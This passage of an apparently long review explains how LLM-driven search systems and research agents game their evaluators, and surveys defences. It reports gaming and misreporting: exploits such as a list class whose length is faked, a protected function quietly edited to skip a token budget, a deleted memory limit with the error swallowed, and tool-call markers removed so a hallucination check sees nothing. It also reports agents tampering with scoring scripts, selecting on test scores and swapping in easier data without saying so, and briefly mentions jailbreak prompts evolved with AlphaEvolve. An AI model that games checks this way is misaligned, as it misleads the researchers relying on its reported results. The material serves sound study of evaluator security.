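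Bäuerle and colleagues gave 11 mathematicians from outside Google DeepMind access to AlphaEvolve for three months. All were faculty members or senior researchers at universities in the US or Europe. Some rarely wrote code, while others were proficient in Python. After a 45-minute introduction, they worked on problems of their own choice in combinatorics, geometry and probability. They ran more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each. The work led to several papers, including the one on hypercubes described earlier.

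The researchers interviewed the participants, read their messages in a channel shared with AlphaEvolve's developers, and logged every experiment with its evaluator and candidates. Two of them independently labelled recurring themes in the interviews and messages, then compared their labels. They concluded that reward hacking was "a frequent failure pattern in AlphaEvolve experiments". One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

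In one case, AlphaEvolve wrote a program that defined its own type of list and "updated the meaning of length". Python makes this easy. When an evaluator asks for the length of an object, Python calls a function that belongs to the object, and a candidate can write that function itself:

```
class Points(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000000
```

The careless cap set evaluator from earlier uses the length of the candidate's list as the score. If a candidate returned four valid vectors in a "Points" object whose length is returned as a million, and the evaluator checked the vectors one by one, they would all pass and the score would be a million.

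This is loophole use, because the object arrives as an ordinary return value and the evaluator's code stays the same. But it comes close to tampering, because the object carries code that runs inside the evaluator. A safer evaluator isolates the candidate and accepts its numerical answer only as plain text, which keeps the candidate's code from running inside the evaluator.

### The critique agent

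AlphaEvolve's interface includes a safeguard against such exploits. The mathematician describes a problem in a chat window, an assistant writes the starting program and the evaluator, and the mathematician tries them out in a short test. At this stage a critique agent reads the set-up and warns of weaknesses. The agent is a language model whose prompt includes a list of known exploits that AlphaEvolve's developers compiled from their own experience.

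The critique agent caught common exploits before the search began, but participants still often encountered others during a run. This is to be expected, because the agent reads the set-up once and looks for known patterns, whereas the search can produce new ones. Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence of how well their diagnostic tools work. They had no comparison group that worked without the critique agent.

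Participants therefore did much of the checking themselves. They typically launched a short run, watched the results, fixed the evaluator and started again before committing to a run of several days. They judged progress mainly from the score chart and pictures of the objects the programs had built.

Fixing an evaluator could create a new loophole. One participant wanted to cut through every edge of a geometric object with as few hyperplanes (higher-dimensional planes) as possible. The number of hyperplanes alone gave the search little guidance, because most edits left it unchanged. The participant asked about partial scores, and a developer suggested rewarding attempts that covered almost every edge. But if the search minimised the number of hyperplanes plus 0.01 for every missed edge, five hyperplanes that missed 20 edges would score 5.2 and beat six that missed none, although only the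 six would solve the problem. The developer proposed a high penalty for missed edges. Another safeguard was to separately track the best score among attempts with no missed edges.

Bäuerle and colleagues give no rate of gaming. Someone could calculate one from the logs, but it would depend on what they counted. If a mathematician encountered an exploit in each of three trial experiments and none in a fourth, three of the four experiments involved gaming, but the final result didn't. "Frequent" could mean that gaming occurred in a high share of experiments or that most participants encountered it occasionally.

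The researchers also had a stake in the findings, because they built AlphaEvolve and the interface. They argue that discovery systems need close human steering, and frequent gaming supports that argument. Still, the participants' remarks agree with the finding, and the participants were experts who were working on problems they cared about, not looking for faults.

### A cache rule that discarded nothing

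Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, traced two failures to individual lines of code. A language model reading a long prompt stores some numbers for every token (a word or part of a word) so that it doesn't have to compute them again. This store, the key-value cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction rule saves memory by discarding the numbers for the tokens that seem least useful.

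The team used OpenEvolve, the open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, to search for better rules. Each candidate rule scored every token and returned a list of tokens to keep. The evaluator applied the rule to a small language model and measured the model's accuracy on RULER, a benchmark of 13 long-prompt tasks such as finding a fact buried in unrelated text.

In one experiment, the team did four runs of 500 iterations each. The winning rules from two runs scored 95.6 in a full test that required them to discard 88% of the tokens. With nothing discarded, the model scored 95.7. The scores were suspiciously close, so the team checked and found that the rules had kept every token.

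The cause was a missing piece of code five characters long:

```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]   # original: the k best tokens
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)        # evolved: all the tokens
```

The function "argpartition" rearranges the list so that the *k* best tokens come last. Suppose tokens A, B, C and D have scores of 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, and the rule may keep two. The function can return C, A, D, B, and the ending "[-k:]" keeps only D and B. Without that ending, the rule returns all four tokens. The evaluator never compared the length of the returned list with the number of tokens allowed, so it scored a rule that discarded nothing as the best yet.

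The budget was part of the task and not a limit on the run, so this was loophole use. Two scoring rules of very different quality had received the same score because the program kept every token, whatever score the rule gave it. When the team restored the missing characters, one rule scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. Once the exploit had appeared, the search could no longer select good scoring rules over bad ones.

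If an exploit wins half of all runs of 500 candidates, the formula from the theory section gives about 1 in 700 for *p*, the chance that a given candidate is the first exploit. But four runs are too few to estimate *p* precisely, and are compatible with anything from roughly 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 200.

### Iteration 1264

In a later run of 1,500 iterations, the team prevented the model from editing the token-selection function by placing it outside the markers for editable code. At iteration 1,073, the best program combined the same three measures of attention as the best rule the team had found by other means. It scored 90.7 with 83% of the tokens discarded, close to that rule's 91.2.

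By iteration 1264, a new program had the top score, 95.6. The language model had rewritten the protected function and dropped the same five characters. The search did not keep the genuine discovery from iteration 1073, but the team reports that earlier program as the run's result and treats the later score as a measurement error.

The evaluator again did not compare the number of tokens kept with the budget, and OpenEvolve did not enforce its markers around the editable code. Its default prompt didn't mention them, and the code that applied the model's edits didn't reject changes outside them. A comment in the program did mark the function as off limits, so the model had some information about the boundary. Changing the function was tampering because it was part of the fixed code that applied the budget.

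The language model was a mid-sized version of Qwen that ran without a reasoning step, so there is no written plan to examine. Dropping the characters may well have been a slip that the search rewarded. Poudel and colleagues recommend stronger reasoning models, which they expect to respect such boundaries more often. They didn't test this, and the circle-packing experiment described earlier suggests the opposite, because the reviewer flagged exploits from the stronger model and none from the weaker one. They also recommend checking the form of every output before scoring it, which doesn't depend on the model.

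### Ten systems problems at Berkeley

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, applied three open-source discovery systems to ten problems in computer systems research, such as scheduling jobs and routing data. The main comparison consisted of 180 runs of up to 100 iterations each. The researchers describe gaming on four problems but don't count the runs or candidates involved.

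One problem was load balancing for language models built from many sub-networks, called experts. Each token uses only a few experts, and heavily used experts need copies on several GPUs. A load balancer decides how many copies to make and where to put them. The evaluator measured balance as the average number of tokens per GPU divided by the number on the busiest GPU, so a perfect score is 1. One program got a high balance score by giving 97% of the experts zero weight.

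For example, if four GPUs handle 40, 20, 20 and 20 tokens, the average is 25 and the balance is 25/40, or 0.625. If a program leaves out the experts that handle 20 of the first GPU's tokens, every GPU handles 20 and the balance rises to 1, but a fifth of the tokens no longer reach their expert. This is loophole use, because the formula measures only how evenly the program spreads the tokens it assigns. The researchers closed the loophole by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

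Another problem was to place several language models on shared GPUs without exceeding the GPUs' memory. One program deleted the variable that held the memory limit. Any later use of the variable would normally cause an error and stop the program, but this one also caught the error and carried on. In simplified form:

```
try:
    fits = memory_needed <= GPU_MEMORY    # GPU_MEMORY no longer exists
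except NameError:
    fits = True
```

This was tampering, because the limit was part of the user's fixed task description. Catching errors is ordinary programming practice, and language models often do it unprompted, so the code alone doesn't show whether the model meant to evade the limit.

In a third problem, a program had to find cheap routes for copying data between cloud data centres. It cut costs by 90% by not sending some of the data. The best legitimate program cut them by about 31% compared with sending a separate copy to each destination. A check that all the data had arrived would have revealed the omission.

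The fourth case includes a separate measure of real performance. The task was to improve a team of language-model agents that write software together. A language model counted the team's failures, such as poor coordination or faulty verification, and the score was 1/(1 + number of failures). If a team has three failures and two of them concern verification, removing the agent that verifies raises the team's score from 1/4 to 1/2.

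When the researchers let the search change the number and types of agents, it removed the verification agent. They also tested the teams on a set of programming tasks. The original team succeeded on 40% of them, and two earlier searches with narrower permissions had raised this to 47% and 53%. Without the verification agent, success fell to 30%.

### Full rewrites and small edits

Cheng and colleagues report that gaming became more frequent and more subtle when the language model could rewrite a whole file instead of making small search-and-replace edits. They attribute the deleted memory limit and the missing data to full rewrites. In the routing problem, the model was supposed to change only the function that finds a path, but a full rewrite also let it change how much data the program sent.

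The mechanism is plausible. If the software confines edits to a marked block, the model can't delete a variable outside it, and the evaluator has fewer violations to catch. But the researchers don't report how many exploits occurred with each method. They also had language models sort the failures in 420 run records into nine types, including reward hacking, but didn't report the share of each type. A fair test would run both methods with the same problem, model and number of candidates, and count the exploits.

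The cache search shows two limits to this protection. OpenEvolve applied a small edit outside the markers, so small edits protect fixed code only if the software enforces the boundary. An exploit can also be a very small edit, such as deleting five characters. If the exploit lies inside the code that the model may change, the evaluator has to detect it.

Restricting a search to small edits may also keep it from ever reaching a very different design. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting with small edits and moving to full rewrites when the search needs more variety. They advise that, before this switch, users remove from the file all code that the search doesn't need to change.

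### Gaming in safety research

Google DeepMind has also used AlphaEvolve in research on AI safety. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work on probes intended to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes a prompt. Using a probe takes far less compute than checking every request with a second language model.

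To test such defences, the team also needed jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful answers despite its safety training. The team used AlphaEvolve to improve the prompt that generates them. In early runs, AlphaEvolve sometimes produced extremely long jailbreaks that crashed the servers running the model. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success, the same as a harmful answer.

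This exploited a loophole and could have misled the team about safety. A high success rate would have suggested that the model was easy to manipulate, when it hadn't answered. The team changed the evaluator to count a missing response as a failure. In the final version of the test, an attack succeeds only if it gets past the monitor and a language model judges the answer harmful, so a blank answer can't count as a success. AlphaEvolve's improved prompt raised the success rate from 20% to 26%.

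Kramár and colleagues write that surprising failures like this were common, but they don't say how common. They also noticed that programs from late in a search contained odd comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". They suspect these came from one of their own prompts, which asked the model for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of. Comments can be useful evidence of what a model was trying to do, but they also reflect the style the prompt asked for.

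### Search scores and test scores

In a separate search, AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs for the probe itself. The search score improved more than the results on test data did. The team attributes some of this gap to noise. Each probe's training starts from random numbers, and some starting points work better than others. A search that trains each design only once will therefore favour designs that happened to get good starting points, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

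The team reduced the noise by training each design from several starting points. Averaging the results from four, for example, cuts the variance due to chance to a quarter.

The improvement was still real. On the final test metric, which weights different kinds of error, the starting design had an error of 3.53% and AlphaEvolve's last design had an error of 2.53%. The researchers trained each design from 100 starting points and repeatedly resampled the results. AlphaEvolve's design did better more than 96% of the time.

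The average conceals large differences between types of attack:

| Attacks the probe missed | Starting design | AlphaEvolve's last design | Counted in the search score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks hidden in very long prompts | 87.9% | 4.8% | Yes |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 11.3% | No |
| Attacks rewritten as stories by a language model | 43.4% | 27.6% | No |

The new probe design improved most on long prompts, which the search score covered. The score left out known jailbreaks and rewritten attacks. The new design did worse than the old one on known jailbreaks but better on rewritten attacks, so performance doesn't always fall on cases the score leaves out. None of this was gaming, since the probes did the intended work on the cases the score included. But a user who looked only at the search score would have missed the decline on jailbreaks.

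### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike the candidates in the systems above, those in the Darwin Gödel Machine are coding agents that edit their own code. The survey *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists it as work from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI. The system keeps an archive of agents and builds a growing tree from them to explore several lines of descent in parallel, according to another survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

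*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an experiment meant to stop agents from making false claims about tools. A coding agent is supposed to run a test and read the result, but a language model can instead write a fake record of a test it never ran. To detect this, the developers had the software insert special markers whenever the agent really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call.

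Two agents in the tree reached good scores in different ways. In the lineage that led to agent 96, the system first improved how it recorded tool calls, which made false claims easier to detect. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without gaming the evaluator, though it only partly solved the problem.

Agent 114 also scored highly without solving the problem. The edit that produced it removed the code that logged the markers. The checking function searched for those markers, so it detected no false claims, whether or not the agent had made any. This was tampering, because the markers were data that the evaluator relied on.

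The developers had explicitly told the system not to change the markers. Nobody has shown that The AI Scientist had a similar instruction when it edited its time limit, so this case is stronger evidence of disregard for a limit. It still doesn't prove an intention to deceive. A comment in the new code described the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which is a common way to tidy code. The model may have ignored the instruction while reorganising the code, and the high score then made the result look like progress.

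The developers also found that gaming was more frequent when they did not hide the checking functions from the agent. This fits the GPU kernel study in which four exploits disappeared after the researchers removed the test details from the prompt.

### The cases compared

| Case | Reported by | Type | Missing check | How the team noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List with a false length | Bäuerle and colleagues | Loophole use | Is the answer plain data? | A participant reported it |
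| Cache rule that kept every token | Poudel and colleagues | Loophole use | Is the list within the budget? | Score almost equal to that of the full cache |
| Protected function rewritten at iteration 1264 | Poudel and colleagues | Tampering | Is the edit inside the markers, and the list within the budget? | Score equal to that of the full cache |
| Zero weight for 97% of experts | Cheng and colleagues | Loophole use | Does every expert have a copy? | Not reported |
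| Deleted memory limit | Cheng and colleagues | Tampering | Is the user's limit still in place? | Not reported |
| Data left unsent | Cheng and colleagues | Loophole use | Did all the data arrive? | Not reported |
| Verification agent removed | Cheng and colleagues | Loophole use | Does the team still complete its tasks? | Not reported, but success on programming tasks fell to 30% |
| Jailbreaks that crashed servers | Kramár and colleagues | Loophole use | Did the model answer? | Not reported |
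| Markers removed | *Darwin Godel Machine* | Tampering | Does the agent still log real tool calls? | Not reported, but the developers traced it to one edit |

Most of the missing checks are for things a person would take for granted, such as a list having the length it appears to have or a delivery service making its deliveries. Each check is easy to write once somebody has seen the exploit, but hard to think of beforehand.

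The cache exploits, like AlphaEvolve's impossible overlap ratios, were discovered because their scores were implausibly good. A candidate that used ChunkKV, an existing eviction rule, but kept 25% of the tokens instead of 12% would have been harder to spot. It would have scored 90.8, compared with 84.6 for the best genuine rule and 95.7 for the full cache.

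## Controlled experiments with research agents

Reports from developers and users show how gaming happens, but most don't count the occasions when it could have happened and didn't. Several research groups have therefore measured how often research agents game an evaluator when given the opportunity. A research agent is a language model that writes code, runs experiments and revises its work to improve a score.

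The meaning of these rates depends on the prompt. An agent that changes the evaluator when the prompt forbids it has disregarded an instruction, whereas the same change under a prompt that mentions only the score may just reflect the lack of a rule against it.

### Agents that could edit the evaluator

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) had agents improve models for three tasks: predicting credit risk, recognising objects in small images and classifying the sentiment of sentences. In each episode, an agent worked in a fresh folder that contained a training script, the evaluation script and the data. The agent proposed edits, and the software applied them and ran both scripts. The researchers prompted the agents to improve the score and did not mention tampering.

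The agents used TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, or a version of Qwen with 7 billion, both very small by 2026 standards. Atinafu and Cohen tested two agent designs with each model, for 40 episodes per task. They ran 240 episodes per model under each of four security settings, or 1,920 in total.

The agents attempted to tamper with the evaluator in about half of the episodes. An attempt was any proposed edit that touched the evaluation script or otherwise changed how the score was calculated or reported, so adding a harmless line to the script, such as one that prints the time, would count. But when the evaluator was unprotected, tampering succeeded in half of the episodes, and reported scores tended to exceed those from a separate reference script.

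The overall rate of 50% could reflect the set-up of one agent design more than a general tendency of the models. Each design accounted for half of the episodes, so the rate would be 50% if one design always edited the evaluator and the other never did. Atinafu and Cohen don't report results for each design separately.

Locking the evaluator reduced successful tampering to zero. An agent could still edit the script in its folder, but the software calculated the score with an untouched copy stored elsewhere. Locking also increased the median running time by 25 to 31%. In control runs with an agent that made no edits, full protection added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra evaluations and checks that an active agent triggers.

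Locking the evaluator doesn't stop an agent from training on test data. The researchers logged no reads of test data during training by either model's agents, but the logging could miss a file that a separate process opened. A scripted attacker that always tried both tampering with the evaluator and reading the test data got the data in all 120 episodes per model when only the evaluator was locked. Blocking only access to the test data prevented this but left the evaluator open to tampering, so the researchers needed both protections to stop the attacker.

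### Shortcuts in the data

Neither protection helps if the flaw is in data that the agent is supposed to use. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted such flaws in three artificial prediction tasks. In one, each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a device, and the same entities appear in the training data and the public test. Each device has its own constant offset. Suppose the measurements suggest a value of 10 for one device, but its values in the training data average 14. Predicting 14 works well on the public test, but this method doesn't help on a hidden test with new devices.

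The training data in the second task contains near-copies of test rows, so an agent can look up the answers. The labels in the third task are random, so no legitimate method can do better than 50% on new data.

Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents 180 times each. Each agent repeatedly edited a solution and scored it on the public test. Two language models then judged the submitted solutions and, on average, classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low partly because it recorded no experiments in some runs. Among runs with recorded experiments, its rate was 46.8%.

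The standard prompt banned editing the evaluator and using the test labels except through it, but did not mention the planted shortcuts. In half of the runs, the researchers added a rule that warned against leakage, duplicates and overlapping entities. The overall rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell most, from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

The 54.0% is the more informative figure, because using a device's history isn't obviously cheating without the added rule. If a company wants predictions for devices it already owns, a good statistician would use that history. The goal in the standard prompt was the lowest error, and its sample experiment log included "try target mean by group" as an ordinary experiment. The judges were also told to count a solution as reward hacking if it reached a misleading score through ordinary optimisation.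 The 60.2% therefore partly measures how often solutions failed to generalise.

A small pilot by the same team suggests that explicit bans can matter more for blatant cheating. The team used *PostTrainBench* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent trains a small language model to do well on a given test. None of four runs cheated under the original rules, which forbid training on test data, but four of five did when four of the rules were removed. The runs differed in length and in the model being trained, so the comparison is rough.

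A ban can also fail when the agent doesn't recognise what the ban covers. In the original *PostTrainBench* experiments, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on evaluation data that a public website had labelled "train". This happened with three of the four base models, in a set of 12 runs.

### Hidden faults in AI scientist systems

A system that writes whole papers can mislead readers without tampering with the evaluator, for example by choosing an easy dataset or reporting only its best result. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested for four such faults in version 2 of The AI Scientist and in Agent Laboratory, another open-source system. They invented a task so that the models couldn't have seen it in training. A program receives a sequence of coloured shapes and must decide whether the sequence satisfies a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles,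 and the fourth shape is red".

The systems had to pick four of 20 benchmark datasets, which ranged from easy to extremely hard. The prompt asked them to justify the choice partly by how well the datasets suited their algorithm's strengths, which mildly encouraged them to pick favourable ones. Agent Laboratory mostly chose by position, taking the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, even though the researchers shuffled the list each time.

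Easy datasets made up a fifth of the list. The AI Scientist chose them 47.1% of the time when the prompt included the best previous score on each dataset, and 18.0% of the time when it didn't. This looks like selection for high scores, but easy datasets also had high previous scores to beat, so choosing one wouldn't necessarily make the new method look like an improvement.

**Data leakage.** In the prompt, Luo and colleagues told the systems to train on the training data, tune on the validation data and report accuracy on a test set whose labels were "withheld". To detect cheating, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. With 20% flipped, even a program that found the exact rule should score only about 80%, so a much higher score means something is wrong.

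Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist trained on the test data in 20 runs each. But The AI Scientist reported 100% accuracy in three runs and 97.5% in another. In five runs, including these four, it had used only part of the data or generated its own. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs. Some of the resulting papers didn't mention the change. If a system replaces the test data with easier data, this is tampering in effect, though Agent Laboratory's logs recorded faster prototyping as the reason.

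**Misuse of metrics.** Luo and colleagues created two equally reasonable accuracy measures, one giving more weight to sequences with many shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. They then corrupted the test labels so that one measure would come out lower. A system that reported only the higher one would be selecting its results. The prompt named both measures and asked for results on "the provided metrics".

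Neither system consistently chose the more favorable measure. When the prompt listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether its score was the higher or the lower of the two. The AI Scientist reported neither measure in 30 to 60% of runs, depending on the condition, and used others such as F1 score instead. Both systems failed to follow the prompt, but the pattern doesn't suggest an attempt to inflate results.

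**Selection after the fact.** The clearest fault was in how the systems choose which experiment to develop or report. Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 research projects and ranked them from best to worst, with the best having the highest training, validation and test scores. They then reversed only the test scores, so the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Each system chose a candidate 200 times in each condition.

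| Candidate chosen | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, test scores reversed | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best training and validation scores | 82.0% | 31.5% | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Worst training and validation scores | 0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

Both systems therefore used test scores to choose a winner, which makes the winner's test score too high on average. If five models each have a true accuracy of 80% and the test has 100 questions, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the best score averages about 84.7%. With 10,000 questions, the best score is only about half a point too high on average. The prompt didn't mention this kind of selection. The software caused the problem by passing test results to the component that chose the winner, so this experiment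 is evidence about the systems' design more than about the model's willingness to cheat.

These faults are hard to detect from the finished paper alone. Luo and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for the four faults in sets of 200 projects, half of them faulty. They had inserted some faults by hand because too few occurred naturally. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is close to chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Accuracy improved most for data leakage, from 45.5% to 80%.

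Even with the logs, the reviewer would raise many false alarms. It detected 78% of faults but flagged 30% of sound projects. If 10 of 100 submitted papers had a fault, it would flag about 8 of those and 27 of the other 90. The experiment didn't test human reviewers, who might do better or worse with the same material.

### Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning

The experiments so far test complete systems, so they can't separate the effect of the search method from that of the model. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compares how many loopholes several search methods found when each started with the same model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen.

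The loopholes were in rules for people and companies. In one environment, a traveller earns points for reaching a destination cheaply and loses points if the airline imposes a penalty. A known loophole is to buy a cheaper ticket to a more distant city, with a connection at the real destination, and leave the airport there. The model wrote a strategy in ordinary language, and a second model simulated its consequences and calculated a score. When a strategy exploited a loophole, the software added a rule against it to later prompts.

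Of the 72 environments, 32 were based on real regulations from which the researchers had removed later fixes. Another 20 contained planted loopholes, and the last 20 moved those same loopholes to fictional worlds. The outcome measure was the share of known fixes for which a method found a matching loophole:

| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Same loopholes in fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
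| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Independent sampling | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Repeated prompting with the new rules | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in real regulations, but evolutionary search matched it on the planted loopholes and did better in the fictional worlds. A frozen model combined with selection can therefore find about as many loopholes as training does, at least in some settings. However, a language-model judge rated evolutionary search's strategies for the real regulations as less feasible, at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 2.8 for reinforcement learning.

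The methods had equal budgets only in the number of strategies they could try, which was 60 per environment. Reinforcement learning also used computing power to update the model's weights, and evolutionary search needed separate steps to combine two earlier strategies and then alter the result. Oved and colleagues found that such differences can be large in program search, where one evolutionary candidate used on average 5.7 times as many tokens as an independent sample. When they gave both methods the same number of tokens and removed exploits, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. Sixty strategies is also far fewer than an AlphaEvolve run tries, so the table can't show which method would find more loopholes in a long search.

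In all four methods, Liu and colleagues prompted the model for a high score within the listed rules and never mentioned loopholes. The strategies counted as loophole use because they followed the rules as written. The researchers also directly told the model to "hack this system and find a loophole". It often refused these requests, but almost never refused during reinforcement learning or independent sampling. They used the direct requests only to measure refusals and don't report how many loopholes these produced, so the experiment can't show whether asking for a loophole works better or worse than searching for a high score.

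One result does separate training from selection. Models trained on the real regulations also found loopholes in the planted and fictional environments. The best of several saved versions found over 15 percentage points more than models trained directly on those environments, though picking the best version probably overstates the advantage. This result supports the suggestion in the theory section that training can produce a habit that carries over to other tasks.

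### Model strength, number of candidates and evaluator quality

No published experiment appears to vary all three within one program search and count how often gaming occurs, but several studies provide partial evidence.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, come closest for evaluator quality. Their system uses evolutionary search to write programs for 30 past machine-learning competitions. In one version, the agents measured and reported their own scores. In the other, the software scored every program on the same data and hid the labels from the agents. The researchers then compared the final programs with human competitors on separate test data. A result of 70 means that the program ranked above about 70% of the competition's entries:

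| Evaluator | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hidden data for every program | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Scores reported by the agents | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

With self-reported scores, two more days of search brought no improvement. The standard errors are around 4 points, so the slight decline could easily be chance, but the difference of almost 20 points after 72 hours is far too large to be chance.

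This curve measures real performance, not gaming. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute most of the stagnation to noise, because agents that divide the data differently each time will sometimes get an easy set of validation examples. They also found bugs in the agents' evaluation code, including one that gave perfect scores on any data and ruined the rest of the search. They don't count how often this happened.

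*FML-bench* (2026) compares research agents over 100 steps and measures how much more they improve on validation data than on test data. A large gap can come from ordinary overfitting as well as gaming, so this measure can't replace a count of exploits.

Oved and colleagues counted exploits on tasks with different evaluators, but did not compare several evaluators on the same task. The evaluator for a system that serves language models could accept a program that answered only 2% of requests. In 22 of 120 runs, the highest-scoring program failed a check of how many requests it answered. On two geometry problems whose evaluators checked the output properly, none of the 240 highest-scoring programs was an exploit. Exploits were more common with the weaker evaluator, as one would expect, but the tasks may also differ in how easy it is to make honest progress.

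In a third task, programs had to plan cheap data transfers, and the evaluator used prices supplied by the candidate program. In 2 of 113 runs, the winning program understated the cost of its plan. Running the program again gave the same false price, so the researchers had to compare its prices with those in the original network.

The evidence on model strength is just as incomplete. In the scheduling problem described in the theory section, 3 of 120 winners from gpt-5-mini were exploits, compared with none of 118 from gemini-2.5-flash. If the models were equally prone to exploits, all three would come from gpt-5-mini about one time in eight. Gemini did produce exploits in the data-transfer task, where three of its winners had false prices.

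Gao and colleagues' curve is still the best measurement of how the number of candidates affects true quality, which first rose and then fell in their experiments with written answers. A program search could produce a similar curve with fairly little compute. Researchers could run one problem many times with a careless evaluator and many times with a corrected one, and record when the first exploit appeared in each run. A run of 10,000 candidates includes the first 100 and the first 1,000, so one set of runs would cover every smaller budget. Repeating the runs with a stronger model would show how the curve changes.

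## Tests of defences

A defence against evaluator gaming can change what a candidate can access, what the evaluator checks, who inspects the winning candidate, or whether the result comes with a proof. Researchers have tested most of these defences on benchmarks for general agents, which get far fewer attempts than a discovery system does. A defence that works on a benchmark may therefore fail in a long discovery run.

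### Google's advice to AlphaEvolve users

Google Cloud's AlphaEvolve documentation page *Reward hacking prevention* recommends five general checks. It gives no figures on how well they work, but known exploits show roughly where each one helps.

| Check | Gaming it can stop | Gaming it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Ban functions that reach the operating system or inspect and change other objects | Much tampering, and some limit-breaking | Loophole use, and tampering by ordinary means, such as changing a list that the evaluator uses later |
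| Confirm that the code outside the markers is unchanged | Tampering with fixed code, such as a deleted memory limit | Exploits inside the markers |
| Run the program twice on the same input | Loophole use that relies on a lucky random output | Exploits that work every time, such as a false price |
| Look for suspiciously short running times | Loophole use through stored answers | Exploits that take a normal amount of time |
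| Keep the scoring code where the model can't read it | Exploits aimed at a specific flaw | Exploits that the search finds by chance or the model guesses |

The cache rule that kept every token would probably have passed all of these checks. Its five-character change was inside the editable code, used no banned function and gave the same output every time. Poudel and colleagues stopped it with a check written for that task, in which the evaluator compared the number of tokens kept with the budget.

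The general checks can also reject legitimate programs. A search program that uses random numbers may give different outputs on two runs unless the user fixes the random seed, and a program that only evaluates a short formula can finish in microseconds. Google recommends fixed seeds, but these give every candidate the same test cases, so it also recommends checking the winning candidates on held-out data.

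The page warns that AlphaEvolve may ignore a constraint if the penalty for breaking it is smaller than the gain. Partial credit carries this risk, as in the hyperplane problem described earlier. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* still recommends partial credit so that the search can build on programs that pass only some tests. For example, a program that passes four of five tests gets 0.8.

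Google's remedy is a very large penalty, such as 10,000 points. Subtracting that would outweigh any ordinary gain, but it would barely affect the circle-packing exploits that scored more than 10^10. An evaluator that returns the penalty instead of the score avoids this problem.

### Separating the evaluator from the candidate

Atinafu and Cohen ended successful tampering in their experiment by keeping an untouched copy of the evaluator out of the agent's reach. *Progress over Points* (2025) applies the same idea to programs that train language models. The model that edits the program may change any part of it, but the evaluator inserts its own data, sequence length and loss function when it runs the program, so changes to these have no effect.

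In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much gaming remains when the evaluator runs separately from the agent. They used 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark that tests agents on command-line work. After the agent finished, their software copied its output files into a fresh sandbox and ran the evaluator there. The researchers told strong models to get full marks without doing the task. Some attackers received descriptions of eight known exploits, and others received the evaluator's code.

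When Claude Opus 5 had the known exploits, its success rate fell from 95.4% to 18.3% after separation. When it had the evaluator's code, the rate fell only from 99.3% to 96.1%. Separation is designed to prevent tampering, and all eight known exploits tamper with programs that the evaluator relies on. A model that has the evaluator's code can look for a loophole instead.

Some tampering also survived because the software at first copied the agent's whole working folder. In one task, test files that the agent submitted could replace the real ones. A user who separates the evaluator therefore also has to decide which files to copy from the agent's folder, and copying only those the evaluator needs is safest.

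*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) let agents read the answers to practice tasks but not change the scorer. Each agent spent up to 48 hours improving a harness, the program that gives another language model its tools and instructions. The agent could study the expected answers, scores and full records of 160 practice tasks, which it needed to find out why the harness failed, but it could write only to the harness and a scratch folder. The scoring code stayed on the host machine, and the model that used the harness never received the answers.

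These controls don't stop an agent from copying practice answers into the harness. *Harmony Harness* (2026) calls this the "soft form" of gaming and notes that it remains possible even when a system blocks all edits to the scorer and the tests. Copying doesn't help the final result in Evo-Bench, because the software freezes the harness, tests it on 448 other tasks and returns nothing to the agent. Huang and colleagues didn't run the benchmark without the controls, so their results can't show how much gaming the controls prevented.

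### The hacker, the fixer and the solver

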